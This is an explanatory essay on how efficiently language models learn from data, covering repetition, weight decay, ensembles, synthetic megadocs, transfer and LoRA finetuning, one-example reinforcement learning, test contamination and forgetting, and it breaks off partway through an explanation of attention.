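Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by only 3 percent. With four times as much computation, compute-optimal training calls for about twice as many parameters and twice as much text. After five years at those rates, a developer would want 32 times as much text, but the web would hold only 16 percent more. The developer would then have to use the extra computation on text they already have.

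### Repeating the text

In 2023, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but that further passes quickly lost value. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured this decline in networks with 23 million to 361 million parameters. For each network trained on repeated text, they calculated how much new text would have given the same loss in a single pass. For example, if four passes over 100 million tokens do as well as one pass over 340 million, the 300 million repeated tokens are worth 240 million new ones, or 0.8 of a new token each.

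Tokens in the second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new token. The average value of repeated tokens fell with more passes and reached one half after about

R ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the number of tokens the network reads, including repeats, and N is its number of parameters. That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and between ten and eleven at 300. Small networks can therefore repeat a given dataset more often than large ones. In separate experiments with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

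Too many passes over the same text make a network worse. Where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, about a quarter of the networks trained on repeated text ended with a higher loss than networks trained on it once. These networks had overfitted, meaning they had learned details of the training text that don't help predict other text. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the damage grows faster than the number of repetitions, most steeply for large networks and small datasets.

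These limits are discouraging for anyone who hopes to train a brain-sized network on only as much language as a child hears, but they depend on how the network is trained. For example, Chai and Xiong got a clearly higher loss when they repeated one piece of the dataset several times before moving to the next than when they spread the repeats out. They also used the same training recipe throughout, and a recipe designed for scarce data can delay overfitting much longer.

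### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues looked for such a recipe. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. With ordinary training methods, their lowest loss was 3.75, even after choosing the best number of passes over the data for each size of network. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Their main change was to weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the examples keep pushing it away from zero. A pattern that appears in thousands of documents does this constantly, while an odd detail in one document does it only when that document comes up, so weight decay discourages memorisation. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, was best for the two largest networks.

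With weight decay, the step size and the number of passes all tuned, larger networks did better at every size they tried. The losses followed

L ≈ 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the size of the network roughly halves its distance from 3.43. In the Chinchilla law, doubling the parameters removes only about a fifth of the parameter term. Large networks can clearly make much better use of a small dataset than ordinary training suggests.

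The same formula predicts little further gain from size. The predicted loss for a network with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit. That network was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe, and one of unlimited size would be only 2.29 times as data-efficient.

### Averaging several models

A group of networks can do better than any one of them. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses on that token are 0.51 and 2.30, an average of 1.41. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.35, for a loss of 1.05. The combined prediction's loss is never higher than the average of the models' losses, and the improvement is largest where the models disagree most.

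Kim and colleagues trained groups of networks, called ensembles, on the same 200 million tokens, giving each network different random starting weights and a different order of text. They averaged the networks' scores for each token before converting them to probabilities. Three networks of 300 million parameters together beat 3.43, the predicted limit for a single network of any size. The members of a large ensemble worked best with twice as many passes through the data and half as much weight decay as a network used alone. These settings make each network overfit more, but the networks overfit in different ways, so averaging removes much of the error.

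| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Multiplier at that loss | Multiplier actually reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, with repetition | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one network | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay, many networks | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The last two estimates assume networks of unlimited size, and the one in the last row also assumes an unlimited number of networks. The ensemble that reached 3.75 had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each.

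In the fitted curves, the standard recipe's loss has a floor of about 1.9, so the drop from 3.75 to 3.17 cut the part that can still fall from about 1.85 to 1.27, or by 31 percent. More data reduces that part slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/D^0.235, where D is the amount of data, so the standard recipe would need about five times as much text for the same improvement.

An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members, which would rule it out for most products. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks generate text, then trained a single new network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original training text. The best network trained only on the original text had a loss of 3.57, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.36 for the new network, which therefore kept 83 percent of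 the ensemble's improvement.

Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher could produce a better student of the same size, with a loss close to 3.43. This is surprising because the teacher's text contains no information beyond what was in the original data and the teacher's random starting weights. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that the student in effect combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start, as a small ensemble would.

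### The 17.5-fold result in mathematics

The largest multiplier in the paper comes from continuing the pretraining of an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues trained it on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web text and tested the results on three sets of mathematics questions.

| Further training | Tokens of mathematical text | Average score (%) |
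|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3 |
| An earlier team's settings | 4 billion | 30.6 |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5 |
| Smaller batches and repeated text | 4 billion | 35.8 |
| Eight such models, averaged | 4 billion | 40.6 |
| The earlier team's settings | 73 billion | 39.2 |

The ensemble of eight models did better than the single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens, which Kim and colleagues count as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. Much of that improvement comes from a weak baseline. Smaller batches alone account for almost 4 of the 10 points that separate the ensemble from the earlier settings on the same text, and the single model was trained without them. The ensemble's narrow lead over that model also comes mostly from one of the three tests, a set of school word problems. The 17.5-fold figure covers only mathematical text and leaves out the much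 larger amount of text that Llama had already learned from.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The Slowrun is a public competition that gives everyone the same 100 million tokens of web text. The lowest loss on unseen text wins, and the track for unlimited computation allows up to 64 of Nvidia's H100 processors for a week. Q Labs (2026), the company that runs it, puts this at about 100,000 times the computation of one ordinary pass over the text. The records improved quickly:

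| Date in 2026 | Method | Loss | H100 hours | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One network with 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Eight such networks, averaged | 3.264 | 54 | 5.2 |
| 19 March | Ensemble of improved networks | 3.045 | 700 | 10.1 |
| 23 April | Larger ensemble with further changes | 3.001 | 2,200 | 12.1 |

The multipliers come from comparing each loss with the reference curve that Mandal and colleagues published. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) announced the March result as tenfold data efficiency. That result came from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. Part of the improvement came from running some of each network's middle layers several times for every token, which adds processing without adding parameters that the network could use to memorise the text.

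The record rose again in June, when Mandal and colleagues reported their multiplier of 12.9. They produced a large ensemble with less computation by training a few networks for a long time and saving a copy of each after every second pass, instead of starting every network from scratch. After each save, they made the training steps large again, which pushed the network away from its current solution, then gradually reduced them so that it settled into another one.

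They also trained each new copy partly to reproduce the predictions of the one before it. Without this step, the multiplier of their 256-pass version would have been about 10.8 instead of 12.0. They then used a small set of unseen text to set each copy's weight in the average. Some copies with fairly poor losses got a lot of weight because they were right where the others were wrong.

Increasing the number of passes from 256 to 960 raised the multiplier only from 12.0 to 12.9. The 256-pass version did best when it used all 128 of its copies, each of which has to process every token. Mandal and colleagues suggest compressing the ensemble into one network, as Kim and colleagues did, but haven't tried it.

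The Slowrun's multipliers aren't directly comparable with Kim's either, because Kim's baseline already repeated its text as often as was useful, while the Slowrun's reference networks were trained on theirs once. When Mandal and colleagues trained one of their own networks in the ordinary way for only four passes, its loss was 3.365, which corresponds to a multiplier of 4.0 on the same curve. The averaging, copying and extra passes together multiplied that by about 3.2.

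### Writing more text from the same documents

Researchers can also use computation to generate more training text from the text they have. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 164,000 web documents, or 200 million tokens. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each document as an encyclopedia article up to 32 times, which produced about 3.7 billion tokens. They then trained a network with 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original and rewritten documents.

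Although the articles read differently from ordinary web pages, they made the network better at predicting web pages. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, a multiplier of 1.48. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the multiplier to 1.64. The best method was to cut each original document into pieces and have Llama write, at each cut, an explanation of how the next piece follows from what came before. This raised the multiplier to 1.80 with less generated text, since the explanations were shorter than the articles. These long combined texts are the "megadocs" of the title.

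The multiplier counts only the 200 million original tokens, although the articles and explanations probably contain some of what Llama learned in its own training. A developer who already has Llama can ignore this, but it matters when comparing the student's data with what a person encounters in a lifetime. The researchers argue that Llama's knowledge doesn't explain all of the gains, partly because more capable students benefited more. They expect the method to work with a generator trained on the same text as the student.

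Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining is designed to work without an outside model. Its generator learns from pairs of related documents in the training set, such as two articles about the same event, and then writes new documents related to the existing ones. Any gain must therefore come from relationships already in the text that ordinary training, which takes documents one at a time, didn't fully use.

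HRM-Text's developers claim that their language model needs about 900 times fewer training tokens than comparable models, and this claim needs the same scrutiny. The model trains on instructions paired with responses. Most of the web isn't written that way, so good answers had to be written or selected. If large language models wrote many of them, HRM-Text benefited indirectly from the trillions of tokens those models trained on. Even if people wrote every answer, the pairs leave out most of what makes web text slow to learn from, and they resemble the questions on standard tests much more than web text does.

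Training an ordinary network of the same size on the same pairs would show how much of the saving comes from the model's design. If the ordinary network did nearly as well, the 900-fold saving would be mostly due to the carefully prepared text, and wouldn't show that the model learns more from each example than other networks do.

### Pretraining on cellular automata

Some researchers have tried to teach a network useful skills before training it on language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how cellular automata would change. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each containing a symbol. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new symbol that depends on its neighbours. The rules in this study were small random networks. Each grid followed a different rule, so a model had to infer the rule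 from earlier steps.

Lee and colleagues hoped that practice at finding hidden rules would carry over to language. They reported that 164 million tokens of training on the grids improved language modelling by up to 6 percent, a larger gain than they got from 1.6 billion tokens of extra natural text. This would be a remarkable result, because the grids contain no knowledge about the world or any language.

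This result has not held up well. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments and at first found a similar benefit, a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). They then changed only the spread of the random starting values for the model's token representations. This improved the model trained without cellular automata by 9 percent, and the advantage of using cellular automata disappeared. The extra training had been making up for poor starting values in the original comparison.

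When both methods used the same total computation, training with the grids never led to a lower loss than training on ordinary text alone. This held even with only 100 million tokens of text, when the model without grids was trained on the same text many times. Stern and colleagues also found that models lost what they had learned from synthetic data soon after training on ordinary text began. Mixing a little synthetic data into every batch prevented this loss of learning but didn't significantly improve the models' language.

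Encouragingly, when computation was plentiful, training on the grids first still helped models with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, even with good starting values. That is about the amount of language a child hears. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens, as one would expect from a small head start.

### Is a different method needed?

Two start-ups, Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation, expect that learning from much less data will require a different method from the one used for today's models. The slowing gains in the Slowrun are a reason to take them seriously, since the record holders already use several times more computation for each small improvement. But only a result on a fixed public dataset, compared with a well-tuned baseline, would show that either company has found such a method.

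The writer Gwern Branwen has proposed training very large networks on small datasets, which is closer to current practice. Results so far give this idea some support. Q Labs found that a network with 2.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 1.4 billion until it was trained with heavy weight decay, and then it did better. Q Labs speculates that large networks tend to learn simple explanations of their data and that weight decay strengthens this tendency.

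Nobody has tested the proposal with a ratio of parameters to data close to the brain's. Mandal's networks had 18 parameters for each token of training text, while an adult has about 500,000 synapses for each word heard. Kim's formula predicts that raising the ratio that far would achieve very little, because a single network's loss on 200 million tokens should never fall below 3.43. But the formula is based on networks of only four sizes, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. If a network 100 times larger had a loss clearly below 3.43 on the same text, the formula would be wrong and Gwern might be right.

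The multipliers reached so far are small compared with the gap between models and people. If the multiplier of 12.9 held at the largest scales, a model that now trains on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 trillion, around 5,800 times the 200 million words in Patel's estimate for an adult. Training for 960 passes over that data would also mean processing about 75 times as many tokens in total as now. Combining this with the gain from megadocs would give a multiplier of at most 23, and only if the two gains multiplied in full.

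The 12.9 multiplier may not hold at trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues' curves suggest that theirs would, but nobody has run either method at that scale. Developers may also already use some of these techniques, in which case they already have part of the saving.

Kim's curves suggest that a thousandfold multiplier with 200 million tokens would require lowering the loss from the standard recipe's 3.75 to about 2.3. The estimated limit for ensembles, 3.17, is less than halfway there.

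A learner may not need a loss that low to have a person's skills, since people are poor at predicting text. But the Slowrun's networks are also weak on simple tests of knowledge. Mandal's best ensemble, trained on about as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered, correctly answered 49 percent of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most with four choices.

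## Finetuning on few examples

A pretrained model can learn a new task from far less data than a network with random weights, mostly because of what it learned in pretraining. Some tasks take a few dozen examples and others take thousands. The most dramatic results, such as doubling a mathematics score by training on a single problem, come mainly from bringing out skills the model already had.

### How much data pretraining is worth

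Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving in units of data. They trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on a collection of 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each pretrained network, they worked out how much more Python a network of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from a random start. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed

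D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for finetuning and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

By the formula, pretraining was worth about 475 times as much Python as the network saw in finetuning. Hernandez and colleagues plotted this case and put the ratio at roughly 1,000, so the formula is only a rough guide here.

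The ratio falls quickly as the finetuning data grows, much as it did for the made-up learner with a head start. With 3 million characters of Python instead of 300,000, the transferred data rises by only half, to about 215 million characters, and the ratio drops to about 72.

Larger networks benefited more. Hernandez and colleagues estimated that ten times as many parameters helped about as much as 100 times as much Python data. This is direct evidence that larger models need fewer examples of a new task, though it holds only when examples are scarce. It also comes from only one pair of domains, and the researchers did little tuning for small datasets.

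The similarity between the pretraining and finetuning data matters too. When code in other programming languages replaced half the pretraining text, the ratio in the worked example rose to about 1,800. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) concludes that a little finetuning data is enough when transfer is strong, but that a large, high-quality dataset is worth its cost when transfer is weak.

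All these ratios belong to the new-task comparison. In a lifetime comparison, the 24 billion characters of pretraining text also count, and they are about 170 times the amount of Python they saved. That would be very inefficient for a single task, but a developer can reuse the same pretraining for any number of others.

Pretraining can even hurt performance. Once networks with a million parameters had more than 100 million characters of Python to train on, they did better starting from random weights than from pretrained ones. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the pretrained weights seemed unable to adapt fully. They suspected that better tuning might fix the problem and that large models might not have it.

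More recent results show that the number of examples needed varies widely between tasks. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* finetuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance. On some tasks, a few dozen examples brought the model to human level or beyond. On others, it barely improved until it had hundreds or thousands of examples, and then improved sharply. The model's accuracy before finetuning poorly predicted how many examples it would need.

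A better guide to a task's data efficiency was whether different examples pushed the weights in similar directions. If they do, learning from one example also helps with the rest. With only 32 labelled examples, all from cases where the model was least confident, this measure predicted data efficiency with an average error of 8.6 percent.

### What LoRA saves

Full finetuning adjusts every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adjusts far fewer numbers, so many people assume it needs less data.

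Much of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. Suppose that one of these, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full finetuning would adjust all 16.8 million of its entries. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. A condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers into 16, and B expands those into 4,096 corrections to the output. Together the two matrices have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 entries, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates, which is 1/128 as many as W has.

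Every entry of B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before finetuning. Gradient descent then changes A and B while W stays fixed. In practice, a constant multiplies BA to control the size of the correction. The correction can alter any entry of W, but it can't alter them all independently. At rank 1, for example, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row.

In the experiments in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, training fewer numbers with LoRA did not let models learn from fewer examples. The company compared full finetuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on two public datasets, one of instructions and one of reasoning, and tuned the step size for each. Loss fell at nearly the same rate with high-rank LoRA as with full finetuning. Low-rank versions kept up until they ran out of capacity, then learned more slowly.

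At best, LoRA therefore needs about as many examples as full finetuning, probably because pretraining has already reduced the number of independent adjustments that finetuning has to make. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites earlier work suggesting that this number may be below 10,000 for a model with 175 billion parameters. If so, full finetuning benefits from the reduction as much as LoRA does.

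Two papers from 2025 claim otherwise, but their results don't show that less data is needed for equal performance. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025), on recognising human activities, LoRA's accuracy stayed at about 98.5 percent of full finetuning's as the share of training data used fell from 70 percent to 30 percent. The paper takes this as a sign of greater data efficiency. But full finetuning reached 95.4 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the data, while LoRA reached only 95.3 percent with 70 percent, so LoRA was less efficient by the usual multiplier.

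*Hybrid Reasoning for Perception, Explanation, and Autonomous Action in Manufacturing* (2025) reports that LoRA needed 81 percent less data to reach "comparable convergence". But the LoRA version performed 7 to 9 percent worse than the strongest alternative, so the 81 percent isn't a saving of data, because training leveled off sooner but at a lower level of performance.

In other comparisons, LoRA did slightly worse than full finetuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites one in which it scored 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points lower on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA did clearly worse when applied only to a network's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The original LoRA paper had recommended applying it only to those layers, so some older results may understate how well LoRA can perform.

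LoRA mainly saves memory and computation. According to Hugging Face's guide for programmers, *LoRA Without Regret*, it can match full finetuning with about 67 percent of the computation. One server can also keep many small corrections in memory and apply a different one for each customer.

### People and models learning the same facts

Nobody can give people and models the same pretraining, but finetuning allows a direct comparison on the same new material. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland taught people and language models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. Einstein and Elvis Presley took second and fourth place, in either order, and Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy filled the other three places, so there were 12 possible rankings.

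The learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and had to judge each one true or false. Each of the four neighbouring pairs had one statement with "better" and one with "worse", making eight in total. The two names in a pair always appeared in the same order. A test then covered all ten pairs in both orders, for a total of 40 statements. To do well, learners had to reverse what they had learned and combine separate facts.

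The human learners were 72 Americans recruited online. They went through the eight statements 20 times, with feedback after each answer and breaks for simple arithmetic. The models were DeepSeek 67B Chat and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Han and McClelland finetuned them with LoRA for 75 passes, repeating the training five times for each ranking. In a separate condition, they put the statements and correct answers in the prompt without changing the weights.

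People took ten repetitions on average to get more than 90 percent of the eight statements right. Finetuned models took 35, and their accuracy hardly rose at first. With the statements in the prompt instead, the models passed 90 percent within two repetitions.

The finetuned models eventually got every one of the original statements right, while people got about 97 percent. On the full test, however, people did better:

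| Ranking learned | People | Finetuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein above Presley | 90% | 79% |
| Presley above Einstein | 86% | 73% |

The finetuned models did no better than guessing when the two names appeared in the opposite order from training. They did somewhat better on pairs separated by one or two others, and better still on the top and bottom of the ranking. The surprising order, with Presley above Einstein, clearly reduced the models' accuracy. People's accuracy also fell a little, but the difference could have been due to chance.

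I wouldn't put much weight on the ratio of 35 repetitions to 10. Han and McClelland tried only eight combinations of LoRA settings, and they point out that learning speed depends on such choices. Their test scores for people also exclude the 18 participants who hadn't learned the original statements well enough. The failure to generalise is more serious, because the models had already learned their training statements perfectly, so more passes would have had little left to correct.

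People who organised what they were learning into a ranking scored about 10 points higher than the others and answered faster, although nobody had told them to make one. Of the 54 people kept in the analysis, 29 reported keeping the whole ranking in mind as they learned, and 37 reported doing so during the test.

When Han and McClelland put the finished ranking in the prompt, a Llama model got almost every test statement right. It also performed at a human level when they gave it only the statements relevant to each question. The model could reason from a good summary of the facts, but finetuning on the facts didn't lead it to form one.

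People in this experiment got more from each statement partly by thinking about it between trials. A developer could imitate this by having a model write out the ranking and its consequences, then finetuning it on the result. That would take more computation but no new facts. Han and McClelland didn't try this, so their study compares people with ordinary finetuning and doesn't show how well a model could learn with the extra step.

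### The reversal curse

A model finetuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Researchers call this the reversal curse, after a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues.

The way gradient descent works partly explains this. Training on "The inventor of the device is Maria Lopez" raises the probability of "Maria Lopez" after the words "The inventor of the device is". It doesn't directly train the model to produce "the inventor of the device" after "Maria Lopez is". A person who understands the sentence knows the relation in both directions, while the model may have learned only which words follow which.

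People aren't perfect at reversal either. Han and McClelland mention a long line of research on whether people can recall word pairs and digit strings backwards. In their own experiment, the participants who didn't use a ranking took longer over reversed statements than over the originals, though they still usually got the answer right.

The reversal curse raises the number of examples needed, because a developer who wants a model to use a fact in several ways may have to supply it in several forms. Web data used in pretraining already provides much of this variety for well-known facts, which appear in many different wordings, but a company's internal documents may state each fact only once.

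### A thousand examples, or one

Other results seem to show that models can learn a great deal from very few examples. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues used their model LIMA to argue that a pretrained model could learn to give high-quality answers to instructions from hundreds or thousands of examples. Two projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, applied a similar approach to reasoning. The s1 team finetuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 selected problems with worked solutions and controlled how long it reasoned before answering. The resulting model matched some leading companies' models at competition mathematics. LIMO used fewer than 1,000 problems.

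In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single geometry problem. At each step, the model made 1,024 attempts at the problem and got a reward for each correct answer. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 percent to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

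Taken at face value, the result means that training on one problem improved the model as much as training on 1,209. Training on the geometry problem also improved the model's algebra and number theory. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology.

Wang and colleagues ranked their candidate problems by first training on all 1,209, so their choice depended on more data than the chosen problem itself. Careful selection wasn't essential, though, since most of the other problems they tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points.

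One of those problems was to find the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail. The final step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58 percent of its attempts and 12.8 in 6 percent. Training on this problem with 12.8 as the target still raised the model's MATH500 score to 72.8 percent.

The model can't have learned much mathematics from that. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box on only 60 percent of the MATH500 questions, and about 40 percent of its responses ended in repetition that could keep it from finishing. When Wang and colleagues used the sail problem but rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong, the score rose to 65.4 percent, a gain about 80 percent as large as the one from rewarding correct answers. Much of the training therefore taught the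 model to finish its work and present it properly.

Another test set the target answer to 929,725, which the model never produced, so it never received a reward. The score still rose to 64.4 percent. The training method included a term that encouraged varied output, and a few steps with that term alone raised the score to 63.4 percent.

A larger version of the model provides more direct evidence that the ability was already there. Its score rose from 51.0 to 75.4 percent when the researchers put the sail problem in its prompt, along with a solution the model had written itself. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised the score to 79.2 percent, only about 4 points more than prompting did.

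The gains from one problem varied between models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by only 5 points, from 40.8 to 45.8 percent. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the specialised mathematical training, improved by about 40 points with the sail problem, from 3.2 to 43.6 percent. It did better when trained on all 1,209 examples instead, reaching 57.2 percent.

### Random rewards and contaminated tests

Even random rewards can improve some models, as might be expected if reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing skills. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

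The same approach barely improved Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse. The Qwen model's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer and harder competition. Researchers have offered three explanations.

One explanation involves clipping, a safeguard that limits how much each update can change a model's choices. Clipping treats likely and unlikely choices differently, so training can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing something like computer code, which helps it with mathematics, and training with random rewards may make it do this more often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training with random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's answers are.

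Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the training data. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8 percent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards leads the Qwen model to retrieve memorised answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a way to check this with newly generated arithmetic problems that can't have been in any model's training data. According to *Checking the Checkers*, only correct rewards gave stable gains on such a test. This is evidence that reinforcement learning does teach models something, since the correctness of the rewards mattered even when models couldn't rely on memorized answers.

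The third explanation is that strong models have more existing ability for training to bring out. Its supporters argue that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The experiments used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a case from outside the Qwen family. Researchers gave a version of OLMo-2 an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, with random tokens in place of the problem, and rewarded its responses by coin toss. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. The results were very different when they gave it only the random tokens.

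The coin tosses contained no mathematics, so the model must have had the ability already. That ability could have come from contamination, useful habits, or both. The difference matters because a model that has only memorised the test won't do better on new problems.

These findings greatly weaken the case that models can learn a new skill from a single example. One-example training is still useful to a developer, just as it is useful to tell a good student to finish each answer and write it clearly. But Patel's claim that models need large amounts of data for each new skill is about abilities a model doesn't have yet. The invented chess ranking was a better test of that claim because it could not have been in any model's pretraining data, and finetuning did poorly on it.

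The results with 1,000 examples probably fall in between. Those examples can show a model how to structure a long solution, which may be a real improvement, but they can't contain all the mathematics in a competition. To measure how much a model learned from them, a researcher would need to test it on new questions and check how often the original model could already solve those questions with a suitable prompt and several attempts.

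### How many attempts reinforcement learning needs

The number of problems is a poor measure of how much practice a model has had. Published figures for four training runs give these totals:

| Training run | Different problems | Rollouts in total | Rollouts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, competition mathematics | About 10,000 | 320,000 | 32 |
| Wang and colleagues, larger dataset | 1,209 | 1.6 million | About 1,300 |
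| Wang and colleagues, one geometry problem | 1 | 2 million | 2 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model | Not stated | 5.3 million | Not stated |

The totals for Wang and colleagues cover training up to the step with the best average score. Training on one problem took more attempts than training on 1,209 problems, and the researchers say their method doesn't save computation.

The model's accuracy on the sail problem approached 100 percent within 100 steps, or about 100,000 of those 2 million attempts, but its average score on other problems kept rising for most of the 2,000 steps. Late in this training, its reasoning about the sail problem turned into gibberish in several languages, while its work on new problems remained readable and accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the known problem acted as a check while the model tried different ways of reasoning.

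Patel's estimate of hundreds to thousands of rollouts for each practice task fits the run with 1,209 problems, but Thinking Machines Lab used only 32 per problem. Each problem can need fewer rollouts when there are more problems to learn from, so the number depends on how a developer divides practice between more problems and more rollouts on each.

A student would not attempt the same problem 1,300 times. A person who gets a problem wrong can look for the mistake, but in this kind of training the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information per attempt. Thinking Machines Lab found that a small correction to the model's weights can easily hold so little information. In its reinforcement learning experiments, LoRA at rank 1 did as well as full finetuning.

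Whether rollouts count as data depends on how they are scored. If a computer can check each attempt against an answer key, the key contains all the outside information, and the attempts are computation, like an agent's imagined play in a video game. If each score requires a laboratory test or an hour of an expert's time, every attempt adds new data, and a thousand attempts may be far too many even if generating them takes little computation.

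### Forgetting

A model can lose old skills as it learns new ones, because the same weights store many skills. Finetuning on legal documents, for example, changes the weights to reduce error on legal text, and nothing in that objective directly preserves the model's knowledge of chemistry.

This happened on a small scale in Wang and colleagues' experiments. After training on the 1,209 mathematics problems, the model's score on ARC-Easy, the school science test, fell from 48.0 to 42.2 percent. After training on the single geometry problem, it rose to 55.8 percent. More training data led to the same gain in mathematics but a worse result in science, and nobody has shown why.

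Developers can limit forgetting by keeping changes to the model small. Many reinforcement-learning methods penalize responses that differ too much from the original model's. LoRA has a similar effect. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that models finetuned on instructions with LoRA stay closer to what they learned in pretraining, while full finetuning fits the new instructions more closely. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) describes the same trade-off.

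Another approach is to mix pretraining text into the finetuning data. When Kotha and Liang did this, they needed less data on the new subject. Protecting old knowledge can therefore help a model learn something new, at least when the two are related.

Forgetting probably also makes finetuning less sample-efficient. Larger training steps would let a model learn more from each example but would also disrupt more of what it learned before. Developers therefore use small steps and many examples or passes. Because LoRA leaves the original weights intact, developers can recover the old model by removing LoRA's correction, but this also removes the new skill.

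## Learning from examples in the prompt

Han and McClelland's models learned new statements much faster from a prompt than through finetuning. On some new tasks, the best models now learn in context from as little experience as people need, though this often takes a great deal of computation.

### What attention does with three examples

Suppose a prompt contains three lines in an invented notation, "2 ◇ 5 → 5, 2", "8 ◇ 1 → 1, 8" and "4 ◇ 9 → 9, 4", followed by the unfinished line "3 ◇ 7 →". A person soon sees that ◇ swaps the two numbers and answers "7, 3". A language model can work this out through attention, the part of the network that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

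For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each earlier token to get a score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight on token i = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

The token then receives the weighted average of the values. Each layer of the network does several of these calculations in parallel, each called an attention head.

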